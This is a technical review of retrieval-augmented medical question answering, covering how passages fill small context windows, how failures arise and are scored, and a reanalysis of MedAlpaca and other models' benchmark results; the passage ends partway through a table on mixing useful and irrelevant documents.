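# Reliability of retrieval-augmented clinical question answering with noisy passages and small context windows

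## How retrieved medical text reaches a small model and fills its context window

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and gives what it finds to a language model along with the question. In medicine, the collection may contain treatment guidelines, research abstracts, textbooks or a patient's own notes. RAG appeals to developers of clinical software because language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and because guidelines keep changing after a model's training ends. Including the current guideline in the prompt should, in principle, reduce both problems.

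Retrieved text does not always help. Several research groups have found that adding it fails to improve the answers of medical models, or makes them worse, and small models are the most at risk. Part of the reason is that a language model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once (a token is the unit of text it reads, often a word or part of a word). The instructions, the question, the retrieved text and the answer must all fit within this limit, called the context window. In the first open medical models, it was about three printed pages.

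### From a question to a prompt

A doctor might ask whether a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 27 can start metformin, and at what dose. The eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. Metformin, a common first drug for type 2 diabetes, builds up in the body when the kidneys filter poorly, and prescribing rules forbid it below an eGFR of 30. She should not start it, and to answer correctly the system has to find the sentence that contains this rule.

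Before the system takes any questions, developers cut the documents into passages (also called chunks or snippets), short pieces that the system stores and retrieves as units. For *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a library of 54.2 million passages with an average length of 221 tokens. It includes 23.9 million abstracts from PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, each kept as one passage and averaging 296 tokens. They split 9,330 articles from StatPearls, a clinical reference work, at the paragraph breaks into about 301,200 passages averaging 119 tokens, and they cut 18 medical textbooks into pieces of at most 1,000 characters. The remaining passages come from Wikipedia.

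The system then indexes the passages so that it can search them without going through all of them each time. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (Li and Zhu, 2026) describes two basic indexing methods and a hybrid of them. A sparse index lists the passages that contain each term, like the index at the back of a book. For a dense index, an embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A sparse search for "eGFR 27" may miss a passage on "severe renal impairment", while a dense search may return a lot of general text about metformin and kidneys that gives no threshold.

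When the question arrives, the retriever, which is the search component, ranks passages by their match with it. BM25, the standard formula for sparse search, favours passages that share words with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrievers compare vectors instead; one of them, MedCPT, learned from 255 million clicks in PubMed's search logs. Xiong and colleagues merged the rankings of several retrievers by reciprocal rank fusion, which scores a passage d as

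score(d) = sum over retrievers r of 1 / (c + rank of d in r's list)

where c is a constant, commonly 60. A passage that comes third in two lists gets 2/63, or 0.0317. It beats a passage that comes first in one list and tenth in the other, which gets 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307.

The system then pastes the k highest-ranked passages (the top-k) into the prompt of the reader, the language model that writes the answer. The template that Xiong and colleagues used for most models begins with an instruction to act as a medical expert and use the documents, followed by the passages, the question with its answer options, and a request to think step by step. The reader has no other access to the library, so if the passage with the threshold of 30 ranked ninth and the system pasted eight, the reader has to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training.

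### The arithmetic of the window

Let W be the window, I the instructions, Q the question, A the room for the answer and L the length of a passage, all in tokens. The largest number of passages that fit is

k_max = floor((W − I − Q − A) / L)

where floor means rounding down. The answer counts because the model writes it one token at a time, and each new token has to share the window with everything before it.

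Suppose a model has a context window of 2,048 tokens, with 100 used for instructions, 150 for the question and 512 reserved for the answer. That leaves 1,286 tokens for retrieved text, enough for six passages of 195 tokens but only two of 512.

The other terms also affect how many passages fit. An exam question that needs only a letter as its answer can use A = 10, which leaves room for nine short passages or three long ones. If the doctor replaces the 150-token question with 900 tokens of the patient's notes, and the longer answer room is restored, the budget shrinks to 536 tokens, enough for two short passages or one long one. Standard test questions also vary a great deal in length. Xiong and colleagues report an average of 17 tokens for one set of yes/no research questions and 177 for questions from the US medical licensing exam.

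Retrieved passages can easily exceed a small context window. Xiong and colleagues retrieved 32 passages by default, and one of the models they tested was PMC-LLaMA, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) and a window of 2,048 tokens. Thirty-two passages of average length total 7,072 tokens, and even 32 StatPearls paragraphs, the shortest kind in the library, would total 3,808. Most of the retrieved text cannot have fitted into PMC-LLaMA's prompt, so the model's score is poor evidence of how 32 passages affect a small model.

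Windows of this size were normal at the time. PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, another medical model, both derive from Meta's LLaMA, released in 2023 with a window of 2,048 tokens. In *K-COMP*, a study of shortening retrieved text, Cho and Lee (2025) note that MedAlpaca had the smallest window of the six readers they compared. Meditron, from the Swiss technical university EPFL in Lausanne, builds on LLaMA's successor, Llama 2. Its 70B version has a 4K-token window (EPFL, *Meditron 70B*), but its 7B version has a 2K-token window, the same length as its training sequences (EPFL, *Model Card for Meditron-7B-v1.0*).

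Models built on Llama 3 doubled the larger figure to 8K tokens. M42, a health company in the United Arab Emirates, lists this limit for its Med42 suite in the *Llama3 Med42 70B* model card, and Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the same figure for OpenBioLLM in *When Cases Get Rare*. MedGemma raised the limit much further in 2025, and Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* lists at least 128K tokens of input and up to 8,192 of output. The passage counts in the table assume the same space for instructions, question and answer as the worked example.

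| Model | Year | Parameters | Window (tokens) | Passages of 195 tokens | Passages of 512 tokens | Source for the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca | 2023 | 13B | 2,048 | 6 | 2 | Cho and Lee |
| PMC-LLaMA | 2023 | 13B | 2,048 | 6 | 2 | Xiong and colleagues |
| Meditron-7B | 2023 | 7B | 2K | 6 | 2 | EPFL |
| Meditron-70B | 2023 | 70B | 4K | 17 | 6 | EPFL |
| Med42-v2 | 2024 | 8B, 70B | 8K | 38 | 14 | M42 |
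| OpenBioLLM | 2024 | 70B | 8K | 38 | 14 | Lee and colleagues |
| MedGemma 1 | 2025 | 4B, 27B | at least 128K | about 650 | about 250 | Google |

An 8K window is still tight for long documents. Lee and colleagues supplied whole published case reports, averaging 2,730 tokens, and could give Med42 and OpenBioLLM at most three. Three average reports take 8,190 tokens, practically the entire window, so any three longer-than-average reports must have lost text. Of the nine models tested, these two gained least from three reports, though they differ from the others in more than window size.

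A medical model with a 128K context window has existed since 2025, and the problem of small windows is largely going away for systems that run on large servers. But many clinical systems cannot run there. Han, Adams and colleagues (2023) argued in *MedAlpaca* that models that require sending data to an outside company suit medicine poorly, and that hospitals need open models they can run on their own premises. Later releases serve the same need. MedGemma 1.5, with 4 billion parameters, is small enough for computers inside a hospital or a doctor's office (heise, *AI Models for Medicine*). *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents the newest version, announced on 3 December 2026, for servers and offline devices. It comes in two sizes, and Faisal (2026), in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*, describes the smaller as a model for phones,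 tablets and laptops, including clinic workstations with no connection.

Such devices have little memory, and a long prompt uses it up. For every token in the window, a model stores two vectors (a "key" and a "value") in each layer to avoid recomputing them for each new word. EPFL lists 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers for Meditron-7B. At two bytes per number, each token takes 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or half a megabyte, so a full window of 2,048 tokens takes one gigabyte. A model of the same design would need four gigabytes for an 8K window and 64 for a 128K window, on top of about 14 gigabytes for the parameters. Newer models such as MedGemma need less because groups of attention heads share keys and values, and developers can also store the numbers with fewer bits, but memory use still grows with the length of the prompt.

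Waiting time also grows with the length of the prompt, because the model has to process the whole prompt before it writes the first word. Li and Zhu timed a 13-billion-parameter model at 10.8 seconds per question without retrieval and 20.7 seconds when their system searched for every question, although the longer time also includes drafting a provisional answer to search with. For reasons like these, developers may cap the prompt well below the model's limit, as in one tablet system, discussed later, that caps it at 4,096 tokens.

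### What cutting does to medical text

A textbook section on metformin might give the starting dose in one paragraph and the kidney threshold three paragraphs later. If software cuts the text by length, the two can land in different passages. The doctor treating the woman with an eGFR of 27 asked about a dose, so the dosing passage probably ranks high. If only two long passages fit, the second may well be about dosing too. The prompt then contains a correct dose but no kidney warning, and an answer based on it could harm the patient.

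Splitting a protocol into passages can also separate steps that must be done in order. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, staff check the patient's potassium before starting insulin, because insulin lowers potassium and a very low level can stop the heart. If the split falls between those steps, the second passage opens with the insulin infusion rate and omits the potassium check.

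Splitting text into passages can also separate a sentence from its subject. "Avoid below 30" is not useful if the drug's name appears only in a heading that was cut off. To prevent this, Xiong and colleagues used the chain of headings above each StatPearls paragraph as its title.

According to Li and Zhu, longer passages carry more context but bring in irrelevant text and slow the system down, while shorter ones are easier to find but may lack the context that makes them usable. They tested two changes to 256-token passages. The first overlaps neighbouring passages by a quarter of their length, and the second searches with 128-token pieces but gives the model the longer passage around each match. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research findings, both gains were small, with overlap scoring 56.1% and small-piece search 56.9%, against 55.9% for passages with neither change. Overlap also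 uses up space in a small window by repeating sentences. Cho and Lee call the cutting of text for retrieval "inherently imperfect", and a single passage length seems unlikely to suit both a drug table and a ten-step protocol. Several benchmarks discussed below vary the length directly.

### Five ways to a wrong answer

When a retrieval-augmented system gets a question wrong, the cause may be the search, the context window or the model that reads the retrieved text, and each needs a different fix.

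The simplest failure is that the retriever doesn't find the answer. Lee and colleagues tried 15 retrievers on questions drawn from rare cases, and most of them ranked the right report first less than half the time. Results depend heavily on the questions, though. PubMedQA's questions were written from abstracts that were in the library, and the retriever that Xiong and colleagues used ranked the right abstract first 79.6% of the time. When the retriever misses the answer, a better reader model helps only if it learned the answer in training.

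Overflow occurs when the prompt and the space reserved for the answer together exceed the context window. The software then cuts text or refuses the request, or the output fails. If the software trims the end of a prompt that puts the passages first, it cuts the question. If it trims the passages, it may remove the one with the answer, which looks like a retrieval miss from the outside. Researchers can easily rule out overflow by counting tokens.

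Passages can cause errors even when they fit in the context window. Distraction occurs when added passages lead a model to answer incorrectly a question that it answers correctly without them. The cause is noise, meaning text that is irrelevant, on topic but without the answer, or wrong. A large window does not prevent distraction. Xiong and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a window of 32,768 tokens, giving it the same 32 passages per question, which took up only about 7,000 tokens. Its accuracy on Indian medical entrance exams fell from 69.88% to 66.65%.

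A passage's position in the prompt may matter too. Language models tend to make better use of text at the start and end of a long prompt than of text in the middle. Xiong and colleagues saw this pattern with GPT-3.5 on two sets of research questions. However, they sorted the questions by where the retriever had placed the right passage, which weakens the evidence because a question whose passage ranks low may be harder for other reasons. Isolating the effect of position requires moving the same passage around within the same prompt.

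Finally, the reader model may fail to use text that contains the answer. Experimenters can test for this with an oracle context, which consists of passages chosen because they contain the answer. Lee and colleagues gave each model the case report from which they had drawn the question, and all the models still made a substantial number of errors. Of these errors, 35.3% of MedGemma's and 28.6% of Med42's were mainly failures to extract or keep the answer that the report supported. Some of the other errors may be partly due to strict marking, since a response that mentioned the right procedure without making it the main recommendation counted as wrong.

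### How researchers score the answers

Much of the evidence is multiple-choice accuracy, the share of questions for which the model picks the right option. The collection that Xiong and colleagues compiled has 7,663 such questions from five sources. Guessing scores 50% on the yes/no questions and 25% on those with four options, so raw scores from different sets are not directly comparable. The standard error of an accuracy p over n questions is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At 67.4% on 500 questions that is 2.1 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two on a set of that size may be due to chance. Multiple choice is also easier than clinical practice, where questions don't come with a list of options that includes the right answer.

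Exact match counts an answer as correct only if its wording is the same as the reference answer's, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. It works for a drug name or a number but is unreliable for longer answers, because "kidney failure" does not match "renal failure".

For answers of a sentence or more, researchers often use similarity scores. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token (a word or word piece) in the model's answer and the reference answer into a vector. Precision P is the average similarity between each token in the model's answer and its closest match in the reference. Recall R is the average similarity between each token in the reference and its closest match in the model's answer. The score is 2PR / (P + R). BERTScore tolerates paraphrase, but it measures similarity rather than truth, so "start metformin" and "do not start metformin", which differ by only two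 words, would probably get close scores. Cho and Lee therefore added UniEval, a model trained to rate text on separate qualities, to check whether an answer agrees factually with the reference.

Language models now commonly grade free-text answers. Lee and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label whether each response was equivalent to the reference, then asked physicians to check 100 of the labels. The physicians agreed with 93. Physicians are better judges of whether an answer is safe, but their time is expensive, so they usually review only a sample.

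The choice of evaluation method can reverse a ranking of models. M42 had a grading model compare answers to 4,000 health questions in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. OpenBioLLM-70B scored 657, and Llama3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller general model, scored 1352. On multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, OpenBioLLM-70B scored higher, at 76.90% compared with 61.64%.

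## A comparison of one passage with five on medical models

Cho and Lee reported one of the steepest known drops in score from adding passages. They gave MedAlpaca-13B, which has a 2,048-token context window, the top-ranked passage for each question and then the top five. On one question set, its average score fell from about 75 out of 100 to under 18. Cho and Lee attributed the drop to the small window and inferred that retrieved text needs reprocessing before a model reads it. Other figures in their study cast doubt on at least the simplest version of that explanation, that five passages were too long to fit.

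Cho and Lee mainly studied a model that compresses passages for the reader. The comparison of one passage with five was a baseline for measuring the benefit of compression, so it used passages exactly as the retriever returned them. They ran six readers, including MedAlpaca, Meta's general-purpose Llama-3-8B and EPFL's Meditron-70B, on three sets of questions that call for written answers. MedQuAD takes its questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites. MASH-QA has consumer questions from the health site WebMD, and a right answer often combines sentences from different parts of an article. Biomedical experts write the questions for BioASQ, a yearly competition built on PubMed.

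The top five passages include the top one, so a model that could ignore useless text would do no worse with five than with one. Going from one to five lengthens the prompt and adds lower-ranked text, which is more likely to be noise, so a drop in the score could come from either change.

### MedAlpaca's scores

The table gives MedAlpaca's BERTScore, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the grades that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave its answers to 1,000 sampled questions per dataset.

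| Question set | BERTScore, one passage | BERTScore, five passages | GPT-4 grade, one passage | GPT-4 grade, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQuAD | 75.05 | 17.57 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| MASH-QA | 76.95 | 31.91 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| BioASQ | 76.86 | 20.93 | 2.09 | 1.32 |

MedAlpaca's scores also fell on UniEval, the model-based measure Cho and Lee used to check factual agreement. Llama-3-8B and Meditron-70B scored nearly the same with five passages as with one.

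The results from those two models rule out some explanations. Llama-3-8B has fewer parameters than MedAlpaca, so a small number of parameters alone did not cause the collapse. Meditron-70B also has medical training, so that alone did not cause it either. Meditron-70B had no advantage in following instructions, since EPFL's model card *meditron 7b* describes it as a foundation model with no instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to carry out requests. Both models have larger windows than MedAlpaca (8K tokens for Llama-3-8B and 4K for Meditron-70B), so the window may be the cause. However, MedAlpaca also differs from them in its fine-tuning data and software settings, and a comparison between whole models cannot separate the effects of these differences from that of the window.

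Adding four passages made the prompt longer and slower to process but barely improved the results on these measures. This supports a modest version of Cho and Lee's inference, that adding more raw passages is a poor use of a prompt. But the average BERTScore could stay flat even if some answers improved and others became dangerous.

### What a BERTScore of 17.57 implies

A model that writes any English at all rarely gets a BERTScore near 18, because the underlying language model gives most English words somewhat similar vectors, and even unrelated sentences score well above zero. Some researchers rescale the scores so that unrelated text scores near zero, but a rescaled 75 would mean answers almost identical to the reference, which is unlikely for paragraphs written by a 13-billion-parameter model.

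Distraction is therefore a poor explanation for the fall in score. Suppose the doctor from the earlier example asks about metformin, and passages 2 to 5 cover diet, insulin and blood sugar targets. A distracted model would write a wrong or irrelevant paragraph about diabetes, but it would still share much of its vocabulary with the reference, so it would lose some points but not most of them.

An empty answer, by contrast, gets exactly zero from the standard BERTScore software. An average of 17.57 could easily arise if most answers were blank and the rest were ordinary. Let p be the share of questions that got an answer, and assume that those answers were as good as the ones MedAlpaca wrote with one passage. Then

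score with five passages = p × (score with one passage) + (1 − p) × 0

and p is simply the ratio of the two scores:

- MedQuAD: 17.57 / 75.05 = 23%
- MASH-QA: 31.91 / 76.95 = 41%
- BioASQ: 20.93 / 76.86 = 27%

On these assumptions, MedAlpaca gave no answer to between 59% and 77% of the questions. This range is inferred from averages, not from a count of blank answers, but it does not depend much on the assumed quality of the answers. If the answers MedAlpaca did give had averaged only 60, it would have answered 29%, 53% and 35% of the questions, still leaving roughly half to 70% unanswered.

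### Whether five passages overflowed the window

In Cho and Lee's timing table, the average five-passage prompt on MASH-QA is 978 tokens long. That is less than half of MedAlpaca's window and leaves 1,070 tokens, or about 800 English words, for the answer.

The same prompt may have more tokens for MedAlpaca than for another reader, because models split text differently and older tokenizers such as LLaMA's tend to break long medical words into more pieces. But to raise the average from 978 tokens to 2,048, MedAlpaca's tokenizer would have to produce 2.1 times as many tokens from the same text, and tokenizers normally differ far less than that on English.

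Some prompts could be much longer than the average of 978 tokens, but only a limited share. If a share q of the prompts had at least T tokens, they alone would make the average at least q × T, so q can be no more than 978 / T. With T = 2,048, at most 48% of the prompts could have filled the window, and only if all the others were empty. If the others averaged a more realistic 600 tokens, the limit would be 26%. Counting 15% more tokens for MedAlpaca's tokenizer raises the 48% limit to 55%, which is still below the 59% of answers that seem to be missing on MASH-QA.

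The window could still be responsible if the software reserved a lot of room for the answer. Programs that run language models usually have a setting for maximum answer length, and some check it against the window before they start. In vLLM, a widely used program of this kind, requests fail if the prompt plus the expected output exceeds the limit, according to an answer in the forum thread *Vllm bench serve not all requests are successful. whats the reason?*. An answer in another thread, *Output truncated without reason*, describes a long prompt making the model stop early and leave its answer incomplete. An incomplete answer would get a lower BERTScore, while a failed request would score zero if the evaluation counts it as an empty answer.

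If 1,024 tokens were reserved for the answer, every prompt above 1,024 tokens would fail. With 15% more tokens, the average MASH-QA prompt would be 1,125 tokens, so more than half of the requests could fail, which would roughly match the scores. Both the window and this setting would then have caused the fall, and reserving 300 tokens instead would recover most of the answers without changing the passages.

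The 978-token figure is for MASH-QA, and prompts on the other sets may have been longer. If the BioASQ passages were whole PubMed abstracts, which average 296 tokens in Xiong and colleagues' library, five would take 1,480 tokens. An answer allowance of 512 would then leave only 56 tokens for the instructions and the question. Ordinary overflow of the context window is therefore more plausible on BioASQ than on MASH-QA.

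### A limit of 512 tokens

The settings that come with a model may limit prompts to fewer tokens than the model can handle. Each model's tokenizer file has an entry for the maximum length, and common software cuts prompts to that length when a developer turns on truncation without choosing a number. bartowski's *medalpaca-7b-exl2 / tokenizer_config.json*, which belongs to a compressed copy of MedAlpaca's 7B version, sets the maximum at 512 tokens. huggyllama's *Update model max length in the tokenizer* changed the same entry to 2,048 for LLaMA-13B, the model on which MedAlpaca's 13B version is built. The entry thus depends on who prepared the file.

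A 512-token limit on the 13B version would fit the pattern of results well. If the instructions and question took 50 to 150 of the 978 tokens in the average five-passage prompt, each passage would average 166 to 186 tokens, and a one-passage prompt would be 236 to 316 tokens long. That would be within the limit, but the five-passage prompt would lose almost half its text. If the question came at the end and the software cut it off, the model would get two or three passages and no question, and might well produce nothing.

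Han and colleagues fine-tuned MedAlpaca using the method of Alpaca, a Stanford project that adapted LLaMA to follow instructions. Alpaca's training code also cuts examples at 512 tokens by default. If Han and colleagues kept the default, MedAlpaca was not fine-tuned on any longer prompts, although LLaMA had been pretrained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens.

The training examples were mostly short. The model card *MedAlpaca 13b* lists about 400,000 items, half of them from ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' questions and doctors' replies. Others come from flashcards, online forums and a medical wiki, with the wiki's paragraphs serving as answers. As the card describes them, these sources train the model to answer questions without a passage to consult. The card's example of question answering does include a context, but only 21 words of it. Han and colleagues also tested the finished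 model without retrieved text, on licensing exam questions. A model trained this way might handle one passage tolerably but stop or ramble when given five, even with over half of its window empty.

### The conflicting GPT-4 grades

GPT-4's grades are hard to reconcile with the blank answers. With five passages instead of one, the average grade rose by 0.20 points on MedQuAD and 0.15 on MASH-QA, and fell only on BioASQ, by 0.77. If individual grades had a standard deviation of about one point, a difference of 0.15 between two averages of 1,000 grades each would be more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the rises.

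The conflict does not depend on the grading scale. Suppose that 77% of the MedQuAD answers were blank and the other 23% were as good as with one passage, averaging 1.65. For the overall average to reach 1.85, GPT-4 would have had to score the blank answers higher than the real ones, at an average of 1.91. The same calculation for MASH-QA gives 1.90 for blank answers and 1.64 for real ones. Alternatively, the real answers could have improved, but if each blank answer got 1 point, the non-blank MedQuAD answers would need to average 4.6, almost three times MedAlpaca's score with one passage.

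The measures agree on BioASQ. Blank answers would need to average 1.03 for the measures to match, which is about what a grader would give a blank answer on a scale that starts at 1.

Sampling cannot explain the disagreement on the other two sets. Among 1,000 MedQuAD questions drawn at random, about 234 would have an answer, give or take 13. Either the graded answers came from a different run than the answers scored with BERTScore, or someone removed the blank answers before grading, or something other than blank answers caused the low BERTScores, such as a fault in how the scoring program read the output. The drop in UniEval scores makes a fault specific to BERTScore less likely, but both programs may have read the same damaged file.

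If only answers containing text were graded, the results would suggest that MedAlpaca used five passages slightly better than one on two of the three sets. Even that would be uncertain, because the questions that still got answers probably had the shortest prompts and may also have been easier.

### A test that would separate the causes

A researcher could resolve most of this from the saved outputs by counting the tokens in every five-passage prompt with MedAlpaca's own tokenizer, marking which answers were blank, and plotting the share of blanks against prompt length. The possible causes would produce different curves.

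| Possible cause | Where blank answers would appear | What would restore the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt plus answer allowance exceeds 2,048 tokens | Abruptly, above 2,048 minus the allowance | A smaller allowance, or fewer passages |
| Tokenizer file cuts prompts at 512 tokens | Abruptly, above 512 | A corrected setting |
| Fine-tuning on short examples only | Gradually, as prompts get longer | Fine-tuning on longer prompts, or shorter prompts |
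| Distraction by lower-ranked passages | At no particular length, and rarely | Removing the irrelevant passages |

A second run could separate the effects of length and content. The researcher would pad the one-passage prompts, on which MedAlpaca did well, with neutral text until they were as long as the five-passage prompts. If the score still collapsed, the lower-ranked passages could not be the cause, since they would not be in the prompt. If the score held up, the content of those passages would be the most likely cause. Running LLaMA-13B on the same prompts would also help, because it has the same context window as MedAlpaca without its fine-tuning.

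The cause of MedAlpaca's failure matters for Cho and Lee's inference that retrieved text needs reprocessing. If the cause was a 512-token setting or an oversized answer allowance, any method that shortened the prompt would raise the score sharply, including deleting four of the five passages. A compressor compared with the five-passage baseline would then get credit for avoiding a technical failure, regardless of the quality of its summaries. A fairer baseline for MedAlpaca is a single unedited passage, with which it already scored 75 to 77. Llama-3-8B and Meditron-70B had nearly flat scores, so their results with compressed text better show whether rewriting passages helps a model interpret them.

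## Benchmarks that vary the number of retrieved passages

Cho and Lee compared only prompts with one passage and prompts with five. Other researchers have tried up to 64 passages, and accuracy rises with the number of passages on some question sets and falls on others. Much of this work uses MIRAGE, the collection of multiple-choice questions that Xiong and colleagues released with MedRAG, their software for running retrieval tests.

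### MIRAGE's five question sets

Three of the sets contain exam questions with four options each. MMLU-Med has 1,089 questions from the medical subjects of a general-knowledge test for language models. MedQA has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and most of them describe a patient. MedMCQA has 4,183 questions from Indian entrance exams. The other two sets contain questions about research findings. PubMedQA has 500, answered yes, no or maybe, and BioASQ-Y/N has 618, answered yes or no.

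PubMedQA normally supplies the relevant abstract with each question. Xiong and colleagues removed the abstract, so the system had to find it in the library. They also hid the answer options from the retriever to match clinical use.

With 32 passages, GPT-3.5's average accuracy rose from 60.69% to 71.57%. The average weights the five sets equally, so one PubMedQA question counts as much as eight from MedMCQA. Accuracy rose by 31.4 points on PubMedQA and 16.0 on BioASQ, but by only 1.6 to 2.8 on the three exam sets, so the two research sets account for 87% of the average gain. The library contains the abstracts that the research questions are based on, while the exam questions have no known source passage.

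When GPT-3.5 searched only StatPearls, which lacks the abstracts, its BioASQ accuracy fell from 74.3% without retrieval to between 57.8% and 61.2%, depending on the retriever. Thirty-two StatPearls paragraphs fill less than a quarter of the model's 16,384-token window, so the loss came from distracting passages rather than overflow.

The six models in the main test received the same 32 passages per question and gained very different amounts.

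| Model | Window (tokens) | Average without passages | Average with 32 passages | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16,384 | 60.69 | 71.57 | 10.88 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 32,768 | 61.42 | 69.48 | 8.06 |
| GPT-4 | 32,768 | 73.44 | 79.97 | 6.53 |
| Meditron-70B | 4,096 | 57.04 | 60.18 | 3.14 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4,096 | 50.24 | 53.38 | 3.14 |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 2,048 | 52.40 | 52.92 | 0.52 |

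The three models whose windows cannot hold 32 average passages gained least. Overflow probably explains part of this, but these were also the weaker models. PMC-LLaMA gained only 0.2 points on PubMedQA, where the top-ranked passage is usually the right abstract. If the software cut the list from the end, that abstract was still in the prompt and the model failed to use it.

### From one passage to 64

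Xiong and colleagues then varied the number of passages they gave GPT-3.5, doubling it from 1 to 64. On the exam sets, each doubling up to 32 passages added roughly the same number of points to accuracy. With eight passages or fewer, the text contained too little useful information and interfered with what the model already knew. Above 32, accuracy could fall. On PubMedQA, accuracy was high with a single passage and fell as more were added. On BioASQ, it jumped with the first passage and kept rising.

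These curves differ because the passages needed to answer the questions appear at different ranks. For PubMedQA, the retriever usually placed the source abstract first and never lower than 18th. A second passage can therefore supply the missing abstract for at most about one question in five and is mostly noise for the others. For an exam question, the useful facts may be scattered over passages ranked, for example, 3rd, 11th and 25th, so retrieving more passages keeps adding useful facts. BioASQ probably behaves more like the exams because several abstracts often bear on the same question.

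The benefit also depends on how much the model knows already. Let a be its accuracy without passages, h the share of its wrong answers that the passages correct, and d the share of its right answers that they spoil. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × h − a × d

and retrieval helps only if h/d is greater than a/(1 − a). GPT-3.5 answered 36% of PubMedQA questions correctly on its own, which gives a threshold of 0.56, so passages could help even while spoiling right answers at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones. On MMLU-Med it answered 72.9% correctly, and the threshold is 2.7.

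With an average MedQA question and the same room for instructions and answer as in the earlier worked example, a 2,048-token window holds only five passages of average length. If small models follow the same exam curve as GPT-3.5, a model with this window can use only the passage counts that help least on exam questions.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but one repetition with a different library and retrieval setup produced similar curves. In *MRAG*, Li and Zhu (2026) again gave GPT-3.5 1 to 64 passages for their benchmark, MRAG-Bench. MedQA accuracy rose up to 32 passages, and PubMedQA accuracy was highest with one or two.

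### Five documents and twenty

Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering*, tested models with small and large context windows using 5 and 20 documents in the prompt. Their benchmark, MedRGB, uses all of MIRAGE's questions except those from MedMCQA. GPT-4o wrote several search topics for each question, and the MedCPT retriever found three passages per topic in MedRAG's library. The researchers sampled the documents for the prompt from these passages. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of their seven models.

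| Model | Window (tokens) | MedQA, none | MedQA, 5 | MedQA, 20 | BioASQ, none | BioASQ, 5 | BioASQ, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 2,048 | 44.5 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 64.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Meditron-70B | 4,096 | 51.7 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 8,192 | 71.2 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8,192 | 82.9 | 73.6 | 79.4 | 82.9 | 84.6 | 89.3 |
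| GPT-3.5 | 16,384 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 87.2 |

(Ngo and colleagues list 4,096 tokens for Gemma-2-27B, but Google released it with 8,192.)

PMC-LLaMA scored almost the same with 5 documents as with 20. Converted into numbers of correct answers, its scores were 399 on BioASQ and 270 on PubMedQA with either number of documents. On MedQA it got 495 questions right with 5 documents and 494 with 20, and on MMLU it got 476 right with 5 and 479 with 20.

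Truncation would produce this flat line. Five documents of average length take 1,105 tokens, nearly all the space that the question, instructions and answer leave in a 2,048-token window. Twenty take 4,420. If the software cuts whatever does not fit, the prompt holds about five documents whether 5 or 20 are retrieved, and the second score is a repeat measurement of the first. A model that had processed all twenty would probably have changed many answers, some for the better and some for the worse. If 10% of its MedQA answers had switched between right and wrong, the two totals would typically differ by about eleven questions.

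A model that ignored the documents would also have a flat line, but at its score without retrieval. PMC-LLaMA lost 5.6 points on MedQA and 6.0 on MMLU with the first five documents, so adding them affected its answers. Ngo and colleagues also attribute the small gains to short context windows. Their sampling fits this explanation less well. They chose documents at random and shuffled them, so the five left after a 20-document prompt was truncated would often differ from the original five, and some answers should have changed. Perhaps the sampling put the same documents first in both prompts, or perhaps their content hardly mattered and the model lost accuracy because the prompt was longer or had a different format.

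Gemma-2-27B, which had room for all 20 documents, gained 3.0 points on BioASQ from the first five and another 5.4 from the next fifteen. On MedQA, though, five documents lowered the scores of six of the seven models, including GPT-4o, which fell from 89.5% to 83.7%. With 20 documents, all of these six except PMC-LLaMA recovered some or all of the loss. GPT-3.5 showed a similar dip with eight passages or fewer, and the dip clearly occurs in large models too. Llama-3-70B fell from 82.9% to 73.6%, so with five documents it got wrong at least 11% of the questions it had answered correctly without them, and more if the documents also corrected some wrong answers.

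On PubMedQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell with more passages in MedRAG but rose in MedRGB, from 59.6% with 5 documents to 71.0% with 20. The likely reason is again the rank of the answer. MedRAG searched with the question, which usually put the source abstract first. MedRGB searched with broader topics and then sampled at random, so the abstract was often missing from a set of five documents.

### Mixing useful and irrelevant documents

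Ngo and colleagues also varied the share of useful documents in the prompt from 0 to 100%. For noise, they used documents retrieved for other questions, and they added "insufficient information" as an answer option. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B. None of these is a small medical model, so the results are weak evidence of how one like PMC-LLaMA would perform. The table shows percent accuracy with five documents.

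| Model and question set | No documents | 0% useful | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, BioASQ | 82.9 | 6.0 | 54.1 | 67.5 | 74.3 | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, MedQA | 82.9 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.1 | 70.8 |
| GPT-3.5, BioASQ | 77.7 | 10.2 | 61.5 | 70.2 | 75.4 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
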